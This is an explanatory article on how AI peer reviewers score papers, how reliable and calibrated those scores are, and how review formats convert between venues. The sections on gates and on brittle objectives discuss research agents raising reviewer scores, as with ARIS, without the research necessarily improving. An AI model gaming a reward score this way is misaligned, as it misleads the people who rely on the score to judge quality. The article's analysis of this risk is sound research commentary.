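# AI-generated peer reviews as proxy signals of research quality

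## How AI reviewers work and where their scores are used

In peer review, other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. In computer science, much of it happens at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI, where volunteer reviewers comment on each submission and score it. Language models now do some of this work. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a program built around one, that reads a paper and returns a review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools while reviewing.

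AI reviewers also assess the work of research agents, which are AI systems that plan studies, run experiments and draft papers with little human help. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Few research groups could read that much, so developers need a quick way to tell promising drafts from hopeless ones, and a review score is the obvious candidate. The score is a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for a quality nobody can measure directly. How well it reflects that quality depends on what goes into a review and on what people or programs then do with the score.

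### What a conference review contains

At least one well-known AI reviewer copies the review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022). On this form, the reviewer first writes a neutral summary that the paper's authors should accept. The reviewer then describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses in originality, quality, clarity and significance, asks questions whose answers might change the reviewer's mind, and comments on how well the authors have addressed the limitations of their work.

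The reviewer then rates the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The overall score runs from 1 to 10, with a written definition for each step. A 6, "weak accept", is for a technically solid paper of moderate-to-high impact with no major concerns. A 3, "reject", is for a paper with, for example, technical flaws or weak evaluation. Reviewers are asked to use the two borderline scores, 4 and 5, sparingly. The last score is confidence, from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (the reviewer knows the related work well and has checked the mathematics).

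No score alone determines whether a paper is accepted. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper and sometimes change their ratings, and an area chair (a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) writes a meta-review and recommends a decision. NeurIPS added the subscores so that area chairs could see why a reviewer gave a particular overall score. A program that extracts only the overall score therefore discards the information an area chair would use to interpret it.

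A review's schema consists of its fields, their scales and which fields may be left blank. Schemas differ even among human venues. AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, dropped the usual strengths-and-weaknesses field for 2026 and has reviewers rate soundness, significance and novelty and justify each rating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), experts graded two agent-written papers on an overall scale of 1 to 6, where 6 was a strong accept, whereas a 6 on the 2022 NeurIPS scale is a weak accept. The meaning of a field can also depend on the type of paper. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, while a paper whose main contribution is a negative result must be surprising to count as original.

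### One paper through the Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer is part of The AI Scientist, a research agent that proposes machine learning ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues built both, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) gives the reviewer's prompts in full, so readers can follow a paper through the whole review.

A software library first extracts the text from the PDF, leaving out the figures. (Yamada and colleagues tried adding a model that could see the figures, but the reviewer's decisions did not improve.) The text then goes into a prompt with the NeurIPS guidelines and a line telling the model that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue. The model is o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It returns a review in JSON, a format that other programs can parse. The review has the same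 fields a human would fill in (summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations, ethical concerns, three subscores, overall score and confidence), plus a preliminary verdict of accept or reject.

The program does this five times with the same model and prompt, so the reviews differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Finally, the model receives all five with instructions to act as an area chair, be "critical and cautious" and look for consensus. It then merges the reviews into one meta-review with a final decision.

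Merging five reviews reduces random error but cannot remove mistakes that all five share, and reviews from one model with one prompt are likely to share many. In tests, merging five reviews was the only addition to the design that consistently improved every measure, but balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) rose only from 0.72 to 0.77, well within the margin of error. The Automated Reviewer also does no literature search, so its assessment of whether an idea is new depends on what o4-mini learned in training. It does not examine code or experiment logs either, which Yamada and colleagues deliberately left out to match what human reviewers usually work from.

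Suppose this process gives a draft a 4, with a comment that the main comparison rests on a single training run. The 4 is the proxy signal. Under the schema, it is a 4 out of 10, a borderline reject. Calibration is how the reviewer's scores correspond to a reference, such as human ratings of the same papers. If people on average give a 5 to the papers that this reviewer gives a 4, then its 4 corresponds to a human 5. The comment about the single run is a process signal, information that helps someone decide what to check or do next without grading the result. Anyone can repeat the run, and doing so is worthwhile whether or not the 4 was fair.

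A single instruction can disturb an AI reviewer's calibration. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers if uncertain, the share of human-rejected papers that it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, and the share of human-accepted papers that it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. The instruction shifted the threshold for acceptance, but the model's ability to rank accepted papers above rejected ones stayed about the same.

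The same thing happened when the team submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. With its default prompt for a top conference, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had scored highly enough for acceptance. This is encouraging, but picking one of the three papers at random would have matched the human reviewers a third of the time.

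### Four uses of the output

A review can serve as advice to the authors. Kirgis and colleagues gave research agents the central question of an unpublished NeurIPS submission, six days and $3,000 of model credits, and told them to send their drafts to three outside AI reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. The tools disagreed. The Stanford reviewer recommended acceptance for early drafts, while the other two were far less favourable, and both agents leaned on the lenient verdict in their final reports. The experts, who had written the original human papers on the same questions, later gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6. (The SIBYL archive, with 51 drafts and three AI reviewers, allows a closer look at this sort of disagreement.)

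AI reviews can also help human reviewers. The largest trial of this so far is the pilot at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

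Unlike the Automated Reviewer, the AAAI system checks a paper in five passes, one each for problems with the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run Python code to test mathematics and code snippets, and search the web for related work. The system then criticizes its own draft review before producing the final version, and a further automatic check flags doubtful reviews for a person to inspect. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

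In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those who answered about the AI reviews found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them above the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in spotting technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. The most common complaint in the written comments was weak judgment of novelty and significance.

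Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and checked whether AI reviews caught them. The full reviewing system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of errors of correctness and 45% of errors in claimed significance.

The survey was voluntary, so the respondents are not a random sample, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. People can also like a review without making better decisions because of it. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. That may be reasonable for a tool meant to provide one more opinion, but it also means that the pilot gives little evidence, in either direction, about what would happen if AI reviews counted toward the decisions.

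The third use is as a gate, a rule that keeps a draft if its score meets a threshold and otherwise discards it or sends it back. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, a second copy of the model reviewed each agent's paper, seeing only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review template. The threshold was "weak accept", and neither agent's paper ever met it. Kong and colleagues describe another agent, ARIS, based on its developers' account of an overnight session. The developers reported that ARIS ran more than 20 experiments, cut unsupported claims and raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. The paper may not have improved as much as its score did.

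Reviewer scores are tempting to use for deciding which work moves forward, partly because firmer checks are scarce. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Finally, the score can be a reward for training. A model writes many drafts, an AI reviewer scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce drafts like those that scored well. Kirgis and colleagues write that a verifier that reliably judged research quality could drive quick progress this way. They could not tell whether today's tools are good enough, because both of their agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as one that could distinguish good work from bad.

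When a review is advice, a person can read it, disagree and ignore it. When its score is used as a gate or a reward, nobody makes that judgement, so any error in the score directly affects what the agent keeps or learns. The organisers of the AAAI pilot avoided this problem by not asking for scores.

### Human scores as a yardstick

Researchers usually evaluate an AI reviewer's scores by comparing them with human scores, which are themselves noisy. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, analysed the individual ratings of 8,655 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and estimated their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between papers rather than between reviewers. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.327, so about two thirds of the variation came from differences between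 reviewers. Averaging cancels some of this noise, and the mean score from the about four reviewers each paper receives had a reliability of 0.663.

This puts a ceiling on what any AI reviewer can achieve. Write the mean human score as Q + E, where Q is the paper's underlying quality and E is the leftover reviewer noise. A perfect predictor would output Q exactly. Its correlation with the mean score would still be only the square root of the reliability:

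corr(Q, Q + E) = √(var Q / (var Q + var E)) = √0.663

That is a little over 0.81, and Huang and Zhou put the maximum at 0.815. A reported correlation of 0.5 with ICLR scores is therefore out of a possible 0.8 or so.

The ceiling depends on the sample. It rises to 0.951 for 232 papers that Huang and Zhou picked to cover the whole scale evenly, because those papers differ more from one another. Also, "underlying quality" here means only the average score that an unlimited number of similar reviewers would give. If reviewers as a group overrate fashionable topics, their inflated scores count as quality.

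Huang and Zhou found that one human reviewer's ranking of ICLR papers had a correlation of only 0.445 with the average of each paper's other reviewers. Their best AI method on the full set of submissions reached 0.204, but it used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and small model, and was given only the abstracts.

Decisions are noisy too. NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two separate committees judged the same papers. Yamada and colleagues give the counts for 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers:

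| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

The committees agreed on 561 of 764 papers, or 73%. Because both rejected about three quarters of the papers, two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rates, would still have agreed on about 61%. Of the 206 papers that the first committee accepted, the second rejected 107, slightly more than half.

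Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer with a human standard, which was how well one NeurIPS committee's decisions predicted another's on the same papers. On ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in o4-mini's training data, the Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as the NeurIPS committee. The comparison is only approximate because the papers came from different conferences. The kinds of mistakes also differed greatly. The second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected and rejected 52% of those it had accepted, whereas the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. If used to screen an agent's drafts, a reviewer with that record would rarely reject a good paper but would let through about half of the bad ones.

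## Three AI reviewers compared on 51 drafts

The developers of SIBYL, a research agent for machine learning, keep almost everything it produces as readable files, including plans, experiment logs, internal reviews and successive drafts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, used these records for several audits, one of which compared three AI reviewers on the same 51 drafts. The audit is small and has many gaps, but each reviewer kept its own format, so it shows some of the problems a developer would meet when connecting different tools to a research agent.

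According to the Sibyl Research Team's web page, *Sibyl Research System*, SIBYL works through 19 stages, from a literature search to a formatted paper. It uses more than 20 specialised agents, including a sceptic that questions statistical significance and a contrarian that challenges assumptions. At the end of each round, other agents review and score the result. A project needs at least two rounds and a score of at least 8.0 out of 10 to pass the final gate. Otherwise SIBYL can run more experiments, rewrite the paper or switch to another idea, so one project can produce a series of drafts.

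### The drafts and their scores

The 51 drafts came from 11 projects, an average of four to five versions per paper. Wang and colleagues call the three AI reviewers the conservative, rubric and long-form tools. The conservative and rubric tools can give an overall score from 1 to 5 as well as subscores. The long-form tool writes a detailed assessment without scores, so Wang and colleagues inferred ratings from its wording.

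All three tools were held-out reviewers. They reviewed the drafts after SIBYL had produced them, and their scores and comments played no part in revising or selecting the drafts.

| | Conservative | Rubric | Long-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an overall score | 35 of 51 | 18 of 51 | None (31 ratings inferred from text) |
| Overall scores | 31 threes, 4 twos | 12 at 4 or above, 6 below 4 | None |
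| Mean overall score | 2.89 | 3.94 | 2.65 (inferred) |
| Number of subscores | 140 | 204 | None |
| Mean subscore | 2.31 | 2.65 | None |
| Consecutive drafts with overall scores | 22 pairs: 20 unchanged, 1 up, 1 down | 3 pairs: 1 unchanged, 1 up, 1 down | None |

The rubric tool gave subscores to all 51 drafts but a numerical overall score to only 18. The developer of a gate based on the overall score would have had to decide whether to pass, fail or request another review for the other 33, which were most of the drafts.

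### How far apart the tools were

The rubric tool's mean overall score was about a point higher than the conservative tool's, a large gap on a five-point scale. A gate set at 4 would have passed 12 of the 18 drafts that the rubric tool scored and none of the 35 that the conservative tool scored. If the rubric tool gave only whole numbers, at least five drafts must have received the maximum of 5 for its mean to reach 3.94.

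However, these averages cover different sets of drafts. The published totals do not show how many drafts received an overall score from both tools, but it could be as few as two. The missing scores could also change the comparison. If the rubric tool had given a 3 to each of the 33 drafts it left without an overall score, its mean would have been 3.33. If it had given each a 2, its mean would have been 2.69, below the conservative tool's.

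The subscores allow a fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues also paired them by draft. On the drafts that both tools rated, the rubric tool's subscores averaged 0.34 points higher than the conservative tool's. This average difference from a reference reviewer is called an offset. It supports the view that the rubric tool is more lenient, though by less than the overall scores suggest. SIBYL's internal scores, roughly converted to the same scale, were also closer to the conservative tool's than to the rubric tool's.

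The totals work out at four subscores per draft. These subscores are harder to interpret in absolute terms because Wang and colleagues do not state the scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, like the one on the 2022 NeurIPS form, the midpoint is 2.5, so the rubric tool's mean of 2.65 would be slightly above the middle and the conservative tool's 2.31 slightly below. On a scale from 1 to 5, both would be below the middle.

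The rubric tool's overall scores look high compared with its subscores. The mean overall score of 3.94 is about 73% of the way from 1 to 5, whereas the mean subscore of 2.65 is 55% of the way if the subscale runs from 1 to 4 and 41% if it runs from 1 to 5. The tool may have rated whole papers higher than their parts. Or the 18 drafts with overall scores may have been better than the rest, in which case the mean of 3.94 overstates the tool's rating of the archive.

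The rubric tool and the long-form tool both average 2.65 in the table, but this is a coincidence. The first figure is an average of 204 subscores, and the second is an average of 31 ratings that Wang and colleagues inferred from prose. The long-form tool appears harsher than the conservative one on these inferred ratings, but rating a few reviews differently would be enough to reverse the order, since a review that praises an idea and criticises the experiments could reasonably be given a 2 or a 3.

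### Scores that hardly move

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a paper's score changed from one draft to the next. The conservative tool gave overall scores to 22 pairs of consecutive drafts, and the score stayed the same in 20 of them. The rubric tool scored only three such pairs, too few to show a pattern.

A flat score is of little use to an agent trying to improve a paper. If the agent revises a draft that got a 3 and the new version also gets a 3, the revision may have fixed a serious flaw, introduced one or only changed the wording. The score gives the agent no basis for deciding whether to keep the revision or what to try next. Even the one rise and the one fall could be chance, because the audit does not report how often a reviewer gives the same score when it reviews the same paper again.

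The lack of movement has a simple explanation, which is that the conservative tool gave nearly every draft a 3. If you pick two of its 35 scores at random, the probability that they are equal is

(31 × 30 + 4 × 3) / (35 × 34) ≈ 0.79

If someone shuffled the scores among all the drafts, about 17 of the 22 pairs of successive versions would still have matching scores, only slightly fewer than the actual 20. The tool mostly gave unrelated papers the same score too, so its scores would be nearly as unhelpful for choosing between projects as for revising one.

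Information theory gives a limit on how much such a score can reveal. If a reviewer gives each score with probability p, the average information in one score, in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible scores. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For 31 threes and four twos, the average is about 0.51 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if all five scores on a five-point scale were equally common. The written comments can contain far more information than the score.

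SIBYL's drafts could change a lot between rounds. One project began with the claim that combining methods for speeding up diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining it, multiplies their benefits. In the second round, experiments showed that some methods interfered with each other and one did almost nothing, so the paper's main claim had to change. In another project, SIBYL checked a draft's numbers against the raw data and cut the headline ratio from 4.1 to 2.7. The published totals do not show how the tools scored these drafts, but a useful measure of progress should register changes this large.

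The flat scores may be due to compression, where a reviewer uses so little of the scale that good and bad papers get nearly the same score. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two models did this, giving average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 to groups of papers whose human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. But SIBYL's drafts may also have all been about equally weak, in which case the conservative tool was right to give nearly all of them the same score.

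There is some evidence that the drafts were weak. SIBYL's supervisor, one of its internal reviewers, scored 39 of the 51 and gave them an average of 6.13 out of 10, below the 8.0 that the final gate requires. But the supervisor is also an AI reviewer, so its scores can't establish that the drafts were weak. Human ratings would help, as would a few papers of known quality mixed in with the drafts, but the audit had neither. It shows that the tools disagree, but not which of them is right. The drafts may all have been poor, in which case the rubric tool's fours and fives were too generous, or some may have been good and the conservative tool missed them.

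### Would optimising the scores backfire?

Wang and colleagues call review scores "poor progress metrics" and argue that optimising them "would create another brittle objective". A brittle objective tracks quality in ordinary cases but stops once something is optimised to raise it. They had already seen a failed replication whose writing score rose while its evidence became much weaker. They found the tools' written objections more useful than the scores, since many concerned specific problems such as weak validation or missing baselines.

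The conservative tool's scores were a poor measure of progress in this archive. The claim about brittleness goes further than the data, because SIBYL never saw these scores and so the audit did not test what happens when an agent optimises for them. If SIBYL had tried to raise them, they might have stayed flat and the effort would have been wasted. They might also have risen quickly once SIBYL worked out what the tools rewarded, whether or not the research improved. The overnight rise in ARIS's score suggests that a score that barely changes under ordinary revision may still change when an agent tries to raise it.

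A difference in the level of scores between tools does not make the scores brittle. If the rubric tool always scored a draft one point higher than the conservative tool, any revision that raised one score would also raise the other, and an agent would choose the same drafts with either tool. A fixed threshold would need adjusting, but that is easy once the offset is known. The choice of tool matters much more when rank agreement is low, meaning that the tools put the same papers in different orders. An agent could then raise one tool's score with changes that leave another tool's score unchanged or lower it.

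The audit does not report rank agreement, and 31 of the conservative tool's 35 scores were threes, so there would be little ranking to compare. Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and reviewers, is a better source. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each submission from 1 to 6. All three had the same prompt, which the organisers had refined to make the scores correlate with human scores on ICLR papers.

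Even with the same prompt and scale, the average correlation between pairs of these reviewers was only 0.48. Constant differences in leniency cannot explain the disagreement, because correlation ignores them. The square of 0.48 is 0.23, so one reviewer's scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in another's. Human reviewers do not obviously agree more. Huang and Zhou report a correlation of 0.445 between one ICLR reviewer and the others. The two figures come from different papers and different kinds of comparison, so they do not show that AI reviewers are more consistent than people. They do suggest that much of the disagreement among SIBYL's three tools would remain if the tools used a common form.

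Agents4Science also had human experts review 79 of the papers without seeing the AI reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09. These two models were the closest to the experts, but an average error of about one point on a six-point scale could easily put a paper on the wrong side of a threshold. Similar human ratings of SIBYL's drafts would have shown whether the conservative tool or the rubric tool was closer to expert opinion.

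### One system and 11 projects

All the drafts came from SIBYL, a system built by Wang and colleagues, who also ran the audit, and all the projects were in computational AI research. The team developed SIBYL alongside their theory of how research agents should learn from mistakes, and they acknowledge that its records are not an independent test of that theory. Versions of the same paper share a topic and often the same flaws, so the 51 drafts provide much less evidence than 51 unrelated papers would. If a tool gave low scores to a few of the longer projects, those projects could account for many of its scores. The conservative tool might have given a wider range of scores to drafts from several agents, including some strong ones.

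Nine of the 51 reviewed versions were missing from the collection of papers that Wang and colleagues used, and four versions in the collection had no reviews. In a project on image augmentation, which alters training images to give a model more varied examples, the latest draft in the collection claimed results from full training runs of 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. The version the tools reviewed described only a pilot with 10 epochs, 100 samples and one random seed. Anyone who matched that review to the latest draft would have applied its score to claims the reviewer had never seen.

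## Why review formats do not convert cleanly

To compare SIBYL's internal scores with those of the three outside tools, Wang and colleagues had to convert a 10-point scale to a 5-point one and written reviews to numbers. Anyone who combines reviews from several sources has to make similar conversions, because there is no standard review form, and even a single conference may change its form from year to year.

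### Scales and midpoints

ICLR has used three different scales in three years (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*). NeurIPS switched from a 10-point scale to a 6-point one in 2025, and a forum post by Joanne lists the new labels. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, uses a 5-point scale with half points.

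| Form | Allowed overall scores | Middle of the range | Meaning of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023–2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 5.5 | Not an allowed score; the acceptance threshold |
| ICLR 2026 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | Not an allowed score |
| ICLR 2027 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Not an allowed score |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | Not an allowed score; between borderline reject and borderline accept |
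| ACL Rolling Review | 1 to 5 in half points | 3 | Accept for Findings |

A short scale loses information that no later conversion can restore. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027, with three reviews per paper and four possible scores, and found that 21% of papers had an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff. Stretching those scores to a 10-point scale would leave the same papers tied.

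Converting to a scale with gaps can also force a score up or down. A 5 out of 10 has to become a 4 or a 6 on the ICLR 2026 form, and that choice can affect whether a paper is accepted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that if average scores alone decided acceptance, moving one random reviewer's score by one level would flip the decision on about 30% of that year's submissions.

The middle of the scale also means different things at different venues. On the ACL Rolling Review form, a 3 recommends publishing the paper in Findings, a companion publication whose main criteria are soundness and reproducibility. The borderline for the main conference is 3.5. If you convert this scale and the NeurIPS scale linearly to a range of 1 to 10, the NeurIPS borderline becomes 5.5 and the ACL borderline about 6.6. A converted average of 6 would then be above the NeurIPS borderline but below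 the ACL one.

The lower ACL scores mainly describe how much work a paper needs. A 2 means the authors could make the necessary revisions by the next reviewing cycle, and a 1.5 means they would need longer. This information would help a research agent decide whether to revise a draft or abandon it, but converting the scores to 3.3 and 2.1 out of 10 removes it.

### Different aspects, and sometimes no score

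ICLR reviewers in 2026 rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. The 2026 NeurIPS criteria are quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICLR's "contribution" overlaps with both significance and originality, so readers cannot tell from a low contribution score whether the reviewer found the work unimportant or unoriginal.

ACL Rolling Review has separate ratings for soundness, "excitement" (which its form calls subjective), reproducibility, datasets and software. A 1 for datasets or software means that the authors submitted nothing usable, so a program that averaged all the ratings would mark down a theory paper for having no software to release. The AISTATS form avoids this problem for soundness by including a "not applicable" option. Its other two options are words rather than numbers, one for papers that are correct or have minor errors and one for papers with major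 errors.

Some review forms have no overall score. For its 2023 conference, ACL replaced the overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement, partly because reviewers can judge soundness more objectively. Anyone who averages the two recreates the overall score that the organisers removed and assumes that soundness and excitement matter equally.

CSPaper's *Introducing Review Rank* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that reports a calibrated score between −5.5 and 5, along with a percentile. In its example, a score of 1.2 puts a paper in the top 7% of 4,858 papers. The comparison group is papers that CSPaper's own ICLR 2025 reviewer had assessed, not the papers submitted to ICLR, so a place in the top 7% does not imply that acceptance is likely.

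Other AI reviewers return only written feedback. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested three whose main output is a list of comments, each tied to a quoted passage:

- OpenAIReview, an open-source program, goes through a paper one passage at a time, checking each against the neighbouring passages and a running summary. Each comment has a title, an explanation and, optionally, a severity label (minor, moderate or major).
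- 'coarse, also open-source, has one agent for the paper as a whole and others for individual sections. An editing step then removes duplicates and filters the comments.
- Reviewer3, a commercial service, returns a small set of high-priority comments.

These lists are easier to act on than a score, since each comment points to a place in the paper. But they contain no overall score to convert, so someone has to invent a rule for producing one.

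### One conversion worked through

Even when both scales are numerical, the converted score can depend on the formula. Wang and colleagues halved the scores from SIBYL's supervisor to put them on a 5-point scale, which turns its average of 6.13 out of 10 into 3.07.

Halving has a flaw if both scales start at 1, because it turns the lowest score, 1, into 0.5. To match both ends of the scales, a score x should become

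1 + (x − 1) × 4/9

For 6.13, this gives 3.28. The two results differ by 0.21, which is larger than the gap Wang and colleagues were measuring. They found that the halved internal scores averaged 0.14 points higher than the conservative tool's on the 27 drafts that had both.

Adding a constant to the halved scores would not fix this, because the difference between the formulas is (10 − x)/18. The difference is zero for a score of 10 and grows to half a point for a score of 1, so the choice of formula matters most for low-scoring papers.

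Wang and colleagues describe the internal scale only as a 10-point scale. If its lowest score is 0, matching the ends of the two scales converts an internal score x to 1 + 0.4x, so the average of 6.13 becomes 3.45. The table compares all three conversions. The two gaps in the first row come from Wang and colleagues. The rest is this reference's own calculation, which assumes that the drafts in each comparison also had an average internal score of 6.13.

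| Conversion | 6.13 becomes | Gap to conservative tool | Gap to rubric tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 3.07 | +0.14 | −0.83 |
| 1–10 onto 1–5 | 3.28 | +0.35 | −0.62 |
| 0–10 onto 1–5 | 3.45 | +0.53 | −0.44 |

SIBYL's internal scores are closer to the conservative tool's under the first two conversions and closer to the rubric tool's under the third. Wang and colleagues call halving a rough conversion and warn against treating the result as a unified measure of quality. Matching the ends of the scales may not be right either, because a supervisor's 6 and a conservative tool's 3 may not describe equally good papers.

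Rounding after a conversion loses more detail. For a chart, Wang and colleagues rounded the halved scores to whole numbers, and 31 of the 39 became threes. One project had internal scores of 5.5 and 6.75 at different stages, and both would become 3 after halving and rounding. Someone who saw only the rounded numbers might conclude that the supervisor used little of its scale, when in fact the conversion had removed much of the variation.

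### Averaging only the scores that exist

When some reviews have no overall score, averaging the rest gives the right answer only if the missing scores would have had the same average. In the SIBYL audit, the rubric tool's mean would have been below the conservative tool's if the rubric tool's missing scores had been low enough.

Scores can also be missing for reasons related to quality. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of ICLR 2025 papers, but only 0.5% of the top tenth. A dataset of only the papers with a final decision would make the reviewers look more generous than they were.

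### Treating labels as evenly spaced numbers

Averaging scores assumes that equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in quality. This is hard to believe of the old ICLR scale, where the step from 5 to 6 is one point and all the others are two. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) lists a 5 as marginally below the acceptance threshold, a 6 as marginally above it, and an 8 as a good paper to accept.

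You could just as reasonably number the six labels from 1 to 6, but this can change which of two papers ranks higher. Suppose one paper gets three 6s and a 1, and another gets four 5s. On the ICLR scale, the first averages 4.75 and the second averages 5, so the second ranks higher. With the labels numbered from 1 to 6, the same reviews give the first paper three 4s and a 1, for an average of 3.25, and the second paper four 3s, for an average of 3, so the first ranks higher.

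An AI reviewer may also receive different score labels than human reviewers did. In the prompts for *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a 6 on this ICLR scale is "Accept" and an 8 is "Strong Accept". A model that follows those labels might give a 6 to a good paper that a human reviewer would give an 8. The scores would suggest a disagreement even if the two reviews were equally favorable.

### Reading comment counts as severity

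For tools that return only comments, a tempting shortcut is to count them and assume that more comments mean a worse paper. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, which they sorted into stronger and weaker groups using citations, conference decisions and human review scores. With every model they tried in OpenAIReview, the weaker papers received more comments on average. But the number of comments differed greatly between models:

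| Model in OpenAIReview | Mean comments on stronger papers | Mean comments on weaker papers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast (xAI) | 2.20 | 6.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 11.12 | 14.62 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 15.78 | 22.15 |

On average, GPT-5.5 left more than twice as many comments on the stronger papers as Grok-4.1-Fast left on the weaker ones. If typical counts are close to these averages, an agent that discarded every draft with more than 10 comments would discard most strong papers reviewed by GPT-5.5 and keep most weak papers reviewed by Grok-4.1-Fast.

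The number of comments also depends on the program that runs the model. When Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the whole paper and a single prompt, it left an average of 7.25 comments on the weaker papers, about a third as many as in OpenAIReview. Merging duplicate comments reduced the counts by roughly 20–30% for two of the smaller models. A revision could therefore seem to fix several problems when only a setting in the reviewing program had changed.

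A count also gives a typo the same weight as a fatal flaw, so a paper whose short review identifies one fatal problem would look nearly perfect. The severity labels help somewhat, since major and moderate comments were more common on weaker papers, but minor comments were not a reliable sign of weakness. When Nguyen and colleagues paired stronger papers with weaker ones, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite left more minor comments on the weaker paper only 34% of the time, counting ties as half, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

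### How reviewer guidelines change the scores

An AI reviewer's instructions are also part of its format. To test how much these instructions matter, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada had three open-weight models score 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions on a scale of 1 to 10, and compared each score with the paper's average human rating (*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, July 2026).

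The models worked without guidelines, with the official guidelines of a conference or reviewing service, or with generated guidelines. To generate guidelines, Li and colleagues sorted human reviews by features such as length, timing and use of references. They then gave 30 reviews from the top group to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a checklist of what reviewers like and dislike. In one version, the model read the checklist and chose a score freely. In the other, it added a point for each good feature, subtracted one for each bad feature and converted the total to a score from 1 to 10.

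The table shows the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared difference from the human rating), so lower values are better.

| Guidelines | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| ACL Rolling Review, official | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, official | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| NeurIPS, official | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten as instructions | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
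| Generated, free score | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Generated, added points | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |

Li and colleagues conclude that official guidelines work best. The NeurIPS guidelines gave the lowest error for all three models, even though the papers came from ICLR, but the ACL guidelines made one model slightly worse than using no guidelines. Checklists generated from the lowest-rated reviews did about as well as those from the best, with errors of 3.14, 3.06 and 3.69, so the choice of reviews seems to have made little difference.

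The comparison with the prompt without guidelines is not entirely fair, because every prompt with freely scored guidelines also explained the scale, for example that a 5 was borderline and an 8 an accept. The prompt without guidelines contained only a request for a rating of overall quality from 1 to 10. Some of the improvement may come from the score definitions. Their absence might also explain why the NeurIPS guidelines lost their advantage when ChatGPT rewrote them as instructions. NeurIPS still had a 10-point scale in 2024, and the rewritten version does not define the overall scores.

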